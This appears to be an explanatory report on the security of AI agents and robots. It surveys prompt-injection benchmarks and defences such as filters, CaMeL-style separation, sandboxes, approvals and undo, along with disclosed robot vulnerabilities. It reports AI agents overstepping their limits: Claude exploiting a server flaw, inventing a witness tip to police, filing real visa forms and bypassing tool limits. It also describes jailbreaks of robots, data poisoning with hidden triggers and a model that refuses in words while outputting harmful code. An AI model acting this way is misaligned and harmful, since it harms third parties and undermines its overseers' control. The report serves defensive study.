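In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic had reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Both can be correct, since a model can do well on one benchmark and badly on another. But a buyer who read only the headline would have overestimated how well the model resists prompt injection.

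Gray Swan repeated the competition in April, June, July and August 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published in November, also describes a new three-week contest with large prizes for hijacking production agents. The contest should be more informative for companies, because they run a model inside software with its own filters and permissions, and an attack that fools the model may fail against the whole system.

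### Harm without an attacker

Assistants with these abilities also do things nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, obtained data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to bypass limits on its web-reading tool. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the server belonged to a university and one of the paid databases to a state agency.

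In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a murder. On July 18, it was running an automated exercise in which it had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. Claude wrote in the form that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

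Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) lists what Claude's instructions prohibited: logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms. Most people would know without being told that inventing a witness statement is wrong. One could argue that "destructive" covers it, but a rule that depends on such an argument is too vague to rely on.

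In another case, Claude submitted a form on a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting. Anthropic did not name the agency. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that Claude sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, in May and August, after practice versions of the pages failed to load. If that account is right, the agent used the real site in place of the practice one.

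Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). When Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. That fits the paid database and the visa forms, but it fits the police tip less well because nothing was blocking Claude there. The exercise rewarded finding something to do on the page, and nobody had told the model that this form was off limits. Training a model to stop at obstacles would therefore help with the database but might not have prevented the tip.

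Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, which seems fair for those it describes. The tip site marked Claude's message as spam and never forwarded it to the police. This was partly luck, because the protection came from the site's spam filter rather than from Anthropic. A more detailed tip might have reached a detective and wasted days of work, or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

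We also cannot tell how common such behaviour is. Rijo points out that Anthropic does not say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it reviewed. In October, it was still searching and was moving on to a much larger pool of lower-risk transcripts. Other developers have had similar problems. In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in its models.

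Anthropic is changing its training in response. It has also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such actions. The monitoring is overdue, since most of the cases came to light only when Anthropic began reviewing transcripts in July. A company that never reviews its assistant's logs might not find out about such actions at all. The Philadelphia police heard about the tip on October 7, almost twelve weeks after Claude sent it, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

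## What contains a conversational assistant, and how well?

A hostile email has to get past several controls before an assistant does any damage. The developer may have trained the model to ignore instructions in emails, and a filter may flag the message. The assistant may lack the permission or network access that the attack needs. If all of that fails, a person may still refuse to approve the action or be able to undo it later.

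The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, divides controls into probabilistic and deterministic ones. Probabilistic controls, such as filters, usually work, but an attacker can keep trying until one fails. Deterministic controls, such as network limits, give the same result every time, although their rules may have gaps. The Forum advises against relying on detection alone, because the same injection may do little in a tightly restricted agent but lead to data theft in one with stored passwords and access to the whole disk.

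### Training and filters

Developers train models to put the developer's rules above the user's requests, and both above text on a web page. This training stops many attacks without interrupting the user. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 949 attacks against each of five models with no other protection. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against the newer Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

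A model can have a low attack success rate without being good at resisting attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a much weaker model, had a rate of 2.1%, but it completed only 28% of ordinary tasks and probably failed at many of the attackers' tasks too. The researchers also warn that GPT-5.5 might not do as well against stronger attacks.

Training can make a model too cautious. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the same test. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it responded to features of a well-known security benchmark, in which case real users would see fewer refusals. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported in an article on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent.

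Filters check what a model reads or what it is about to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that uses both kinds. One filter scans files, web pages and tool results for prompt injections. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the prompt but still passes the text on. A second filter, itself a language model, checks risky actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the pages the agent has read. A hijacked agent therefore can't use its explanations to get an action approved, and hostile text on a page doesn't reach the filter directly.

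The action filter works in two stages. A fast check flagged 8.5% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000, a rate that would annoy users. A slower check of the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4%, but it also missed more of the dangerous actions. The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

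Attackers don't need suspicious phrases. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks that fraudsters use on people. For example, an email with a supplier's new bank details may look ordinary. Testers have defeated many published filters by adapting their attacks to them.

A filter's benefit is also hard to measure when the model is already well trained. All 720 attacks on auto mode failed in the outside test described earlier, but only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same Claude models with the safeguards off, so the filters had almost nothing to catch. The benefit was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on. Anthropic commissioned this comparison, and OpenAI has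 since updated the reviewer.

### Credentials, permitted destinations and sandboxes

Filters make a hijack less likely. The next group of controls limits what a hijacked assistant can do.

The first control is to give the assistant narrow credentials that expire quickly. If the office worker's assistant gets access to one folder for ten minutes, someone who steals its key can read only that folder, and only until the key expires. A hijacked assistant can still misuse the folder during those ten minutes. Short-lived permissions are also inconvenient for recurring jobs. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, an assistant that updates a calendar from the inbox every day might need its user to renew the permission each morning. Some developers offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent acts without the user's credentials, so it can compare suppliers' public prices but can't check an order.

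Narrow credentials offer little protection if the agent can also reach broader ones. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other keys. In another case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access, and it chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked this, but it would be safer if the agent could not grant that role at all.

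Lists of permitted sites and tools can stop an assistant from sending data to an unknown recipient. Some developers have agents open a link automatically only if its address is already publicly indexed. An address that an attacker has just made up to carry a user's data would not be indexed. OpenAI says its link check prevents only leaks through the address itself, so a permitted page may still contain false information or hostile instructions.

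ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, described earlier, is stricter. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026) reports that it also disables certain tools outright. OpenAI introduced the mode together with "Elevated Risk" labels, which mark certain features of ChatGPT, Atlas and its coding tool Codex but don't block anything. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* acknowledges that some network features carry risks that the industry's defences do not yet fully address.

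Some developers keep directories of vetted add-ons and let companies test any others in a sandbox before giving them real data. These controls keep out add-ons that are malicious from the start, but not malicious updates.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what running software can reach. It suits a coding agent, which can do much of its work on copied files without a network connection. Anthropic considers sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new ability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Sandboxes are less useful for an office assistant because its mailbox is on a server outside the sandbox. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits email, a hijacked assistant can still send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

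### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) addresses this problem by tracking where the data in each action came from. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an assistant between two models. One model plans and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a second model that has no tools.

Suppose the office worker types, "Find Bob's address in my last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting." Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, uses a request like this to explain the design:

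1. The planning model reads the request but not the email. It writes a short program that gets the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends a reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it where the planning model can't see it.
3. The reading model extracts the address. It can only return a value in the required format, in this case an email address.
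4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from an untrusted email, so it is untrusted too.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the address belongs to a known contact, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the reading model might try to follow it, but it cannot forward anything, and the program has no forwarding step. The attacker could still get the model to return a false address for Bob. With only the two models, the reminder would then go to the attacker. The tags prevent this because permissions stay attached to the data, so an address taken from an email doesn't become trusted when a model processes it.

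CaMeL makes assistants less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on multi-step professional tasks without policies, leaving only its separation of planning and reading active. Compared with no protection, it lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. In their separate security test, it reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

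The policies have a further cost. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks, three times each, and compared it with their own agent, Randori:

| System | Tasks done, GPT-5.2 | Tasks done, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL with policies | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 588 |
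| Randori | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 2 of 864 |

The separation alone stopped more than 99% of the attacks. In two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool or file that the plan would never use. The policies stopped the rest but cut task completion almost in half. The attack totals differ because some of the CaMeL runs did not finish.

*SecureClaw* (2026) describes a rival defence to CaMeL and reports that an adapted version of CaMeL caused a similar loss of usefulness on a broader set of tasks. It blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The rival defence completed 59 but did not stop every attack.

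Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), a team led by Microsoft researchers, argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons exaggerate how much security policies reduce an agent's ability to complete tasks. The tests count a task as failed if a policy blocks an action, although a person could approve that action in a real product. The unprotected agent can take every action, as if someone had approved them all. The researchers suggest counting the approvals an agent needs instead. By that measure, data tags save work because an agent only has to ask about actions that break a policy.

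The agent Prudentia takes the policies into account when it plans, and it can ask the user to trust a whole document. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once rather than approve ten actions. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than an earlier defence that also uses tags.

Endorsement is convenient but risky, because it covers anything an attacker has put in the document. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it specified. The attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request, and the agent endorsed it. Tags can't solve this problem, because the user did ask the agent to follow the file. CaMeL also can't stop the supplier whose website slants a product comparison, because a bad summary from the reading model is enough for that attack to succeed.

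### CaMeL's successors

Several projects in 2026 fix particular weaknesses of CaMeL. Garby and colleagues found flaws in CaMeL's tracking that could leak private data or make untrusted text look trusted. They built a programming language for agents, which Randori runs on, with a computer-checked proof that the language's tracking does not have this class of flaw. The guarantee depends on developers labelling data sources correctly, and is weaker wherever an agent endorses something.

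Peters-Gill and colleagues found that when one CaMeL agent passes a job to another, the second treats the message as a trusted request, even if part of it came from a hostile web page. Their multi-CaMeL sends instructions and untrusted data separately. It reduced the attack success rate from 0.2% to zero but lowered completion of the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before any tool runs. If a company requires an agent to get approval before cutting a computer off from the network, CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long and expensive investigation. CaMeLoT finds the problem at the start and prompts the planning model to fix it. The check requires simplifying the program, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

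Assistants that operate a computer through its screen are much harder to protect this way, because they normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the planning model write out every possible branch in advance. These plans average about 40 branches, compared with about four for tasks with ordinary tools. This version keeps at most 57% of the performance of the best models. An attacker can still trick the reading model into choosing the wrong branch, for example with a fake cookie notice. Policies are little help here because a click might close a window or confirm a purchase.

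These designs therefore suit assistants with well-defined tools and predictable jobs. Companies also have to write and maintain the policies. This makes Willison nervous because he still finds such rules difficult after two decades in application security.

### Do people read what they approve?

An approval step can stop a bad action that no rule anticipated, but only if the person reads the request. In the experiment described earlier, testers caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests, but this is weaker evidence of carelessness because most requests are harmless.

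Human testers caught little that the automatic check missed. Auto mode let 116 of the 1,053 commands through, and the testers caught just six of those. They were working in a practice environment, so people guarding their own files might be more careful.

About 62% of users have at some point switched off approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals bypassed. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals people click through can create an "illusion of oversight".

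Anthropic responded by asking people less often. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as a preview in March. The mode became available to all users in July and the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August. In October Anthropic announced that the mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans. If the filter blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

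Anthropic also has weaker evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

Auto mode is clearly better for someone who approves everything without reading, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably worse for someone who checks every action carefully.

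People may also pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some users probably reject a plan because they want a different solution, so these rates don't measure safety alone. Still, it makes sense to save approvals for a few important decisions. A company could let its assistant sort and draft mail freely but require approval before it sends money to a new bank account.

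### Logs and undo

Logs help a company find out what happened and limit further damage, but they don't stop an action. The software around the model is a good place to record actions, because every tool call passes through it. OpenAI offers audit logs to companies that use ChatGPT. Logs are only useful if someone or something checks them, and they may contain private messages that human reviewers shouldn't read. The Frontier Model Forum lists privacy-preserving monitoring as an open problem. The company should also keep the logs where the agent can't change them, or a hijacked agent could delete the evidence.

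Undoing an agent's actions can repair some of the damage. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes saving the current state before an agent does anything destructive, so that the owner can restore it. A separate process that the agent can't modify keeps the saved copy. Fokou's system blocked 98.9% of 280 test attacks, but that result doesn't measure how reliably it reverses harm. Saving copies takes storage, and someone still has to notice the mistake before the copies expire.

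Making actions reversible can also reduce the number of approvals. In auto mode, Claude Code edits files inside the project folder without a check by the action filter, because developers can review and reverse the changes in their version history. An office assistant could have similar freedom to reorganise files if the company keeps old versions, but it should have less freedom to send them, because restoring a backup doesn't reverse a leak.

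## What goes wrong with robots?

A hijacked robot can often leak or delete files, as a hijacked office assistant can, because it has cameras, storage and a network connection. It can also run into someone, and its owner can't reverse an injury the way they might restore deleted files from a backup.

A robot has three layers that can fail. The device and network layer consists of its computers, wireless links, phone app and cloud account. The perception layer consists of its sensors and the software that interprets them. Newer robots also have a model that turns language into movement. Suppose a worker asks the factory robot to move the full crates to the loading bay. A fault in any layer could cause a dangerous movement, put the robot out of action or turn it into a surveillance device:

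| Layer | Dangerous movement | Lost availability | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device and network | An intruder steers the robot into a worker | An intruder keeps rebooting it | An intruder watches through its camera |
| Perception | It fails to detect a worker and keeps moving | It detects an obstacle that isn't there and stays put | It misjudges its position and films a private area |
| Model | It follows a planted instruction to drop a crate | It follows a planted instruction to abandon the job | It follows a planted instruction to photograph documents |

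Break-ins at the device layer are usually the most serious, because the software for perception and language often runs on the same computers. An intruder with full control of those computers can tamper with all the software on them.

### The Unitree disclosures

Much of the public evidence about break-ins concerns robots made by the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that this is because Unitree's robots are affordable and easy to get. The company's long list of known flaws therefore doesn't show that its robots are less secure than its competitors'.

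On September 20, 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in four Unitree robot models that let anyone within Bluetooth range take complete control of a robot through the feature that connects it to Wi-Fi. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the flaw database of Spain's national cyber security agency, classifies the flaw as command injection, which is closely related to SQL injection. Developers already know how to prevent command injection, so there was little excuse for it in a new product.

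According to Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China*, every G1 humanoid and several other models used the same built-in encryption key, so a key taken from one robot worked on the rest. Makris and Finisterre called the flaw "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could find and infect others nearby without human help, although their published demonstration only rebooted the robot.

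In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to take over the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's humanoid robot. One starts over Bluetooth and the other from the robot's local network. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists two flaws behind the Bluetooth attack, missing authentication and a memory error in which a program writes data beyond the space reserved for it.

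Unitree's cloud service would also give any logged-in customer the secret key to a robot without checking whether the customer owned that robot. The service was another confused deputy, since it had the authority to unlock every robot and used that authority for any customer who asked.

| | September 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed models | Go2 and B2 robot dogs, G1 and H1 humanoids | G1 EDU, firmware up to 1.5.2 |
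| Weakness | Command injection, shared encryption key | Missing authentication, memory error, no ownership check in the cloud |
| Spread between robots | Possible, according to the researchers | Tested on two robots in one room |
| Fix | Unitree said on September 29 that most fixes were complete | Ownership check added in July 2026, new firmware in September |

The August fix added an ownership check, which blocked the attack as Laflamme had demonstrated it but left the flaws inside the robot. On August 28, The Hacker News could not find a firmware version that Unitree had confirmed as safe (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). In Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Laflamme says that firmware 1.5.5.0, released on September 1, reportedly blocks the attack, but he hasn't checked it himself. Owners should install it, though they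 can't yet be sure that it works.

Unitree handled the second disclosure much better than the first. In 2025 it stopped answering Makris and Finisterre, who went public after months of little progress. In 2026 it fixed the cloud service before publication and paid Laflamme a reward. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal.

New flaws have kept appearing despite better communication. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-27510* describes how the Go2 ran users' programs without checking whether someone had altered them. Another Go2 flaw, again command injection, followed in October 2026, 13 months after the first disclosure. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) rates its severity at 9.4 out of 10.

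Laflamme says an intruder could spy through a G1's cameras and microphones, change how the robot moves, replace its AI models or disable its collision detection. The robot weighs about 90 pounds, so he worries about it running into a child. He also points out that a thief could walk it out of the building.

Robot owners might be under surveillance even if nobody has hacked their robots. Mayoral-Vilches found that Unitree robots sent data to servers in China without notifying their owners, and he thinks the data could include sound, images and maps of the surroundings. A patch against hackers wouldn't stop the robots from sending this data.

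### Other robots

Similar weaknesses turn up in very different machines. The security company IOActive (2026) found 38 flaws, 16 of them critical, in a robot lawnmower, a window cleaner and a powered exoskeleton. All three left important functions open to anyone who could connect. The exoskeleton's flaws are particularly worrying because the user is wearing it.

In July 2026 INCIBE published three flaws in the Vision 60, a robot dog that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams. The worst, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026), let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi watch its cameras, steer it and operate its emergency stop without logging in. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that INCIBE's advisory lists no fix.

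Factory robots have had serious flaws too. Tech Edition's *Universal Robots flaw exposes industrial machines to remote hijacking* describes a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs the company's robotic arms. Attackers who could reach a particular service on the factory's network could inject commands without logging in. The flaw had a severity score of 9.8 and affects versions before 5.25.1. Factories can fix it by updating the software, but they have to stop the production line to do so.

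Shark's robot vacuums show how a flaw in a cloud service can expose far more robots than a Bluetooth attack can. Each vacuum connected to the cloud with a digital certificate, but the certificate's permissions also covered other people's vacuums in the same region. A researcher bought two vacuums and used the certificate from one to control the other. On models with the necessary hardware, he could see the live camera, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. This violated the principle of least privilege, since a vacuum never needs permission to control other vacuums. The company fixed the flaw on its own servers in July 2026, so owners didn't have to do anything.

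A new public database suggests that such weaknesses are typical. A hacker group called the Robotic Hacking Community launched it on December 2, 2026, and Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises its first analysis. Of 255 flaws specific to robots, an attacker could exploit 167 over a network with no login and no action by the user. About half (127) had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software, though some of the others may have unrecorded fixes. The group's estimate that 81 of the 255 could seriously affect physical safety is its own judgement, not a count of accidents.

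### Sensors and perception

An attacker can also mislead a robot without breaking into it. For example, someone could put up a printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, that makes the robot's vision software misread what it sees. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that attacks through the surroundings bypass digital defences entirely. These attacks may also keep working after a software update or on a different model.

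*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers can target more than a robot's cameras. Many robots also measure the position and speed of their own joints. If those readings are wrong, a sensible command can send the arm to the wrong place. An attacker might also poison the training data so that the model behaves normally until it encounters a particular object or joint position. This is a realistic concern because developers often train robots on demonstrations from many sources. One popular collection has about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions.

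Perception also fails without an attacker. Ma and colleagues mention driving systems that missed pedestrians in unusual light or weather, with fatal results. They argue that small errors grow as they pass from perception to planning to movement. For instance, a robot that misjudges its heading by two degrees will be about 35 centimetres off course after ten metres, which could be enough to hit someone standing beside its path.

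Ma and colleagues find that robots often fail to slow down or look again when their perception is uncertain, because the perception software rarely passes a measure of that uncertainty to the planning software. The planner then treats a guess that a corridor is empty as a fact.

A robot's sensors can pick up an attacker's instructions as well as false readings. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, a report from a Taiwanese security conference in 2026, describes a demonstration on a physical robot dog. The security company VicOne had trained the dog to strike a fighting pose when it saw a picture of a boxer and to make a heart gesture when it saw a picture of a smiling woman. When a researcher held a flyer with large words about combat in front of the woman's picture, the dog raised its paws to fight.

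The demonstration shows that printed text can change what a real robot does, but VicOne had taught the dog the fighting pose beforehand, so it isn't evidence that a flyer could make an ordinary robot attack someone. VicOne also sells robot security, so it had a reason to make the demonstration look dramatic.

### Talking a robot into it

Language models control robots in two main ways. In one, the model is a planner that breaks a request into steps, and ordinary code translates each step into motor commands. In the other, a single vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a request and outputs movements directly. Some of these models produce movements as tokens, just as a chatbot produces words.

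The best-known attack on such robots is from 2024. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, introduced RoboPAIR, an automated method for finding requests that get a robot to do something its model should refuse. They tried it on three systems:

- Dolphins, a self-driving model from NVIDIA, with full access to the model.
- A Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics with GPT-4o as its planner, with partial knowledge of the system.
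- A Unitree Go2 robot dog that used GPT-3.5, with no access beyond giving it commands.

RoboPAIR succeeded 100% of the time on all three systems. This mattered because two of them were physical robots and the attack on the Go2 needed no inside knowledge. The result is now mainly of historical interest, and the 100% rate is not a good estimate for a robot bought today. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones are often much better at resisting attacks, at least in office tasks.

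A model's training to refuse harmful requests in conversation may not carry over to movement. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which a model refuses a command in words but still outputs the code that carries it out. The robot's controller runs the code regardless of the refusal. A person who heard the refusal would think the robot was safe when it was about to move.

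Vision-language-action models may have a deeper version of this problem. Developers usually train them to copy human demonstrations. The standard training objective, as Li and colleagues describe it, rewards the model for reproducing the demonstrated movement. That objective doesn't teach the model when to refuse. Developers can add training that does, but they can't assume that the robot will inherit refusal behavior from the chatbot it was built from.

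A harmless request can also lead to a harmful movement. Huang and colleagues give the example of telling a robot to move forward, which is fine in an open space but could be catastrophic next to a person or a cliff. A filter that reads only the words cannot tell these situations apart. Text filters work for chatbots because some content, such as instructions for making a weapon, is harmful almost anywhere, but few movements are harmful in almost every setting.

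Even a plan that suits the situation can fail if it leaves out physical details. The instruction "Put the crate on the top shelf" doesn't specify the crate's weight, how firmly to grip it or how fast to swing the arm. Ma and colleagues argue that language leaves out the things physical safety depends on, such as force, friction and timing. They mention robot arms that misread an instruction to move quickly and used too much force. Better reasoning might prevent some of these mistakes, but a model would still need measurements such as the crate's weight.

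Robots are in one way harder to attack than chatbots, because the attacker has to get the model to write commands that the robot can run. Huang and colleagues note that ordinary chatbot jailbreaks often fail on robots because the resulting plan contains logical errors or calls functions that don't exist. This protection is accidental, and Robey and colleagues designed RoboPAIR to get around it. The protection may also weaken as models get better at writing working code for robots.

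### What researchers have tested since

Since RoboPAIR, research has moved from jailbreaks to hidden triggers in training data, misleading images and attacks on robot teams. Much of it still uses old models or simulated robots. For example, *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested prompt injection on a team of robots that share a planner, in a simulated kitchen. The robots had to put food or tableware in the fridge, or slice food. The attacker wanted them to break a mug and an egg, or to put a knife in the microwave.

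The attacks made the robots do harmful things and complete less of their real work. Some of the damage was permanent. For example, a robot that breaks a mug can no longer put it in the fridge. Instructions planted in one robot's observations also affected its teammates, since the planner read all the robots' observations in a single prompt. Giving each robot a separate call to the model made the attacks less successful but didn't stop them.

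We can't infer much from these results about how often an attack would work on a real robot. Nagaraja and colleagues used only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, because the system's original model was no longer available. They ran each attack five times, without any safety filters, and inserted the hostile text directly into the robot's observations. A real robot would have to read the text from a sign through its camera and might misread it. The simulator also doesn't model injuries or fires. The study does show convincingly that a shared prompt lets an attack spread through a team.

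Most tests on physical robots are demonstrations. Besides VicOne's flyer, Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports on a new kind of attack on AI-controlled robots, shown on a Unitree Go2 at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. VicOne also ran a robot-hacking contest at the DEF CON 34 conference, where 16 teams solved nearly all of the main challenges at least once. That is weak evidence about commercial robots, because contest organisers normally choose problems that people can solve. A demonstration proves that an attack is possible, but finding out how likely it is would take many repetitions on robots people actually buy.

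### When stopping is the attack

An attacker may want a robot to stop. Industrial robots have protective stops to protect people, which halt the machine automatically when, for example, someone comes too close. An attacker who can make a sensor falsely detect a person can keep a robot idle for hours, even though the safety system is working correctly.

Suppose a worker needs two minutes to check the area and restart the crate robot after each stop. A false warning every ten minutes would then take up a fifth of the robot's working time. If the same warning reached 50 robots, the warehouse would lose the work of ten. An attack would also be hard to prove, because a dirty sensor can cause the same symptoms.

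False warnings can eventually cause injuries as well. After the twentieth one in a shift, a worker may restart the robot without looking, or a manager may have the sensor's sensitivity turned down, and either could mean that a real danger is missed.

Attackers can also stop a robot through its other layers. Li and colleagues list "freezing attacks", which make a vision-language-action model stop acting. An attacker could keep a robot out of action by repeating the reboot that Makris and Finisterre demonstrated. An intruder could use the Vision 60's emergency stop directly. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026) describes a related flaw in the same robot that let an attacker disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

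The harm caused when a robot stops depends on what it is doing. A vacuum that stops in the hallway is a nuisance, but a military robot that stops during a patrol may leave people exposed, and a hospital robot could be carrying medicine that a patient needs. The robot itself can also be in danger if it stops halfway across a road.

Remote control of a stop function is also dangerous because someone who can stop the robot may also be able to restart it. The Vision 60 flaw exposed the commands to start and pause the robot along with the emergency stop. Someone might walk up to a robot because it has stopped, and an intruder could then start it again.

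### How many real attacks are there?

Nearly all the cases above come from researchers working on their own robots. Publicly documented attacks on robots in everyday use seem to be rare. In 2024, however, Australia's ABC News reported that hackers had taken over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities, shouted abuse through the speakers and used one vacuum to chase a dog. There is no public evidence that criminals have used the Shark flaw.

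This is somewhat reassuring, because injuries would be hard to hide if attackers were regularly crashing factory robots into people. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes the practical risk to most UK households as small. That seems reasonable, since a Bluetooth attacker has to be nearby and most criminals can make more money from email fraud than from hacking a robot dog.

But we can infer very little about spying or lost working time from the lack of reports. A vacuum that sends its camera images to a stranger still cleans the floor, so its owner may not notice. A factory that finds its robot frozen will probably call a technician rather than the police. Companies that discover a break-in often prefer not to publicise it.

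Official records can also be misleadingly reassuring. OffSeq lists the October Go2 flaw as "not known to be exploited", but that status dates from less than half an hour after the entry appeared, when hardly anyone could have looked for attacks.

The number of attacks could also rise quickly as robots become more common. The researcher who studied Shark's vacuums watched one cloud region for 24 hours and saw the kind of reply linked to the command feature from vacuums with about 674,000 different serial numbers. This does not mean that anyone hacked those vacuums, but a criminal who had found the flaw first would not have needed to be near them to exploit it.

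## What contains a robot, and how well?

An intruder, or a language model acting on misleading input, can make a robot's software command almost any movement. Factories therefore add a second, much simpler system that limits the robot's speed, force and range of movement, whatever the main software commands. It does this without having to identify whether a command came from a worker, an intruder or the model.

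Suppose the crate robot's model commands the arm to swing at 2 metres per second while a worker is standing nearby, and the limit near people is 0.25. The safety system measures the arm's actual speed, without using the model's plan, and stops the motors if the arm is over the limit.

### Functional safety

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control system working reliably. Unlike a fence, a speed limit works only if the sensor, the controller and the brake all work. Machine builders therefore usually duplicate the important parts. Two channels make the same check, and the robot arm stops if either one detects a problem or they disagree.

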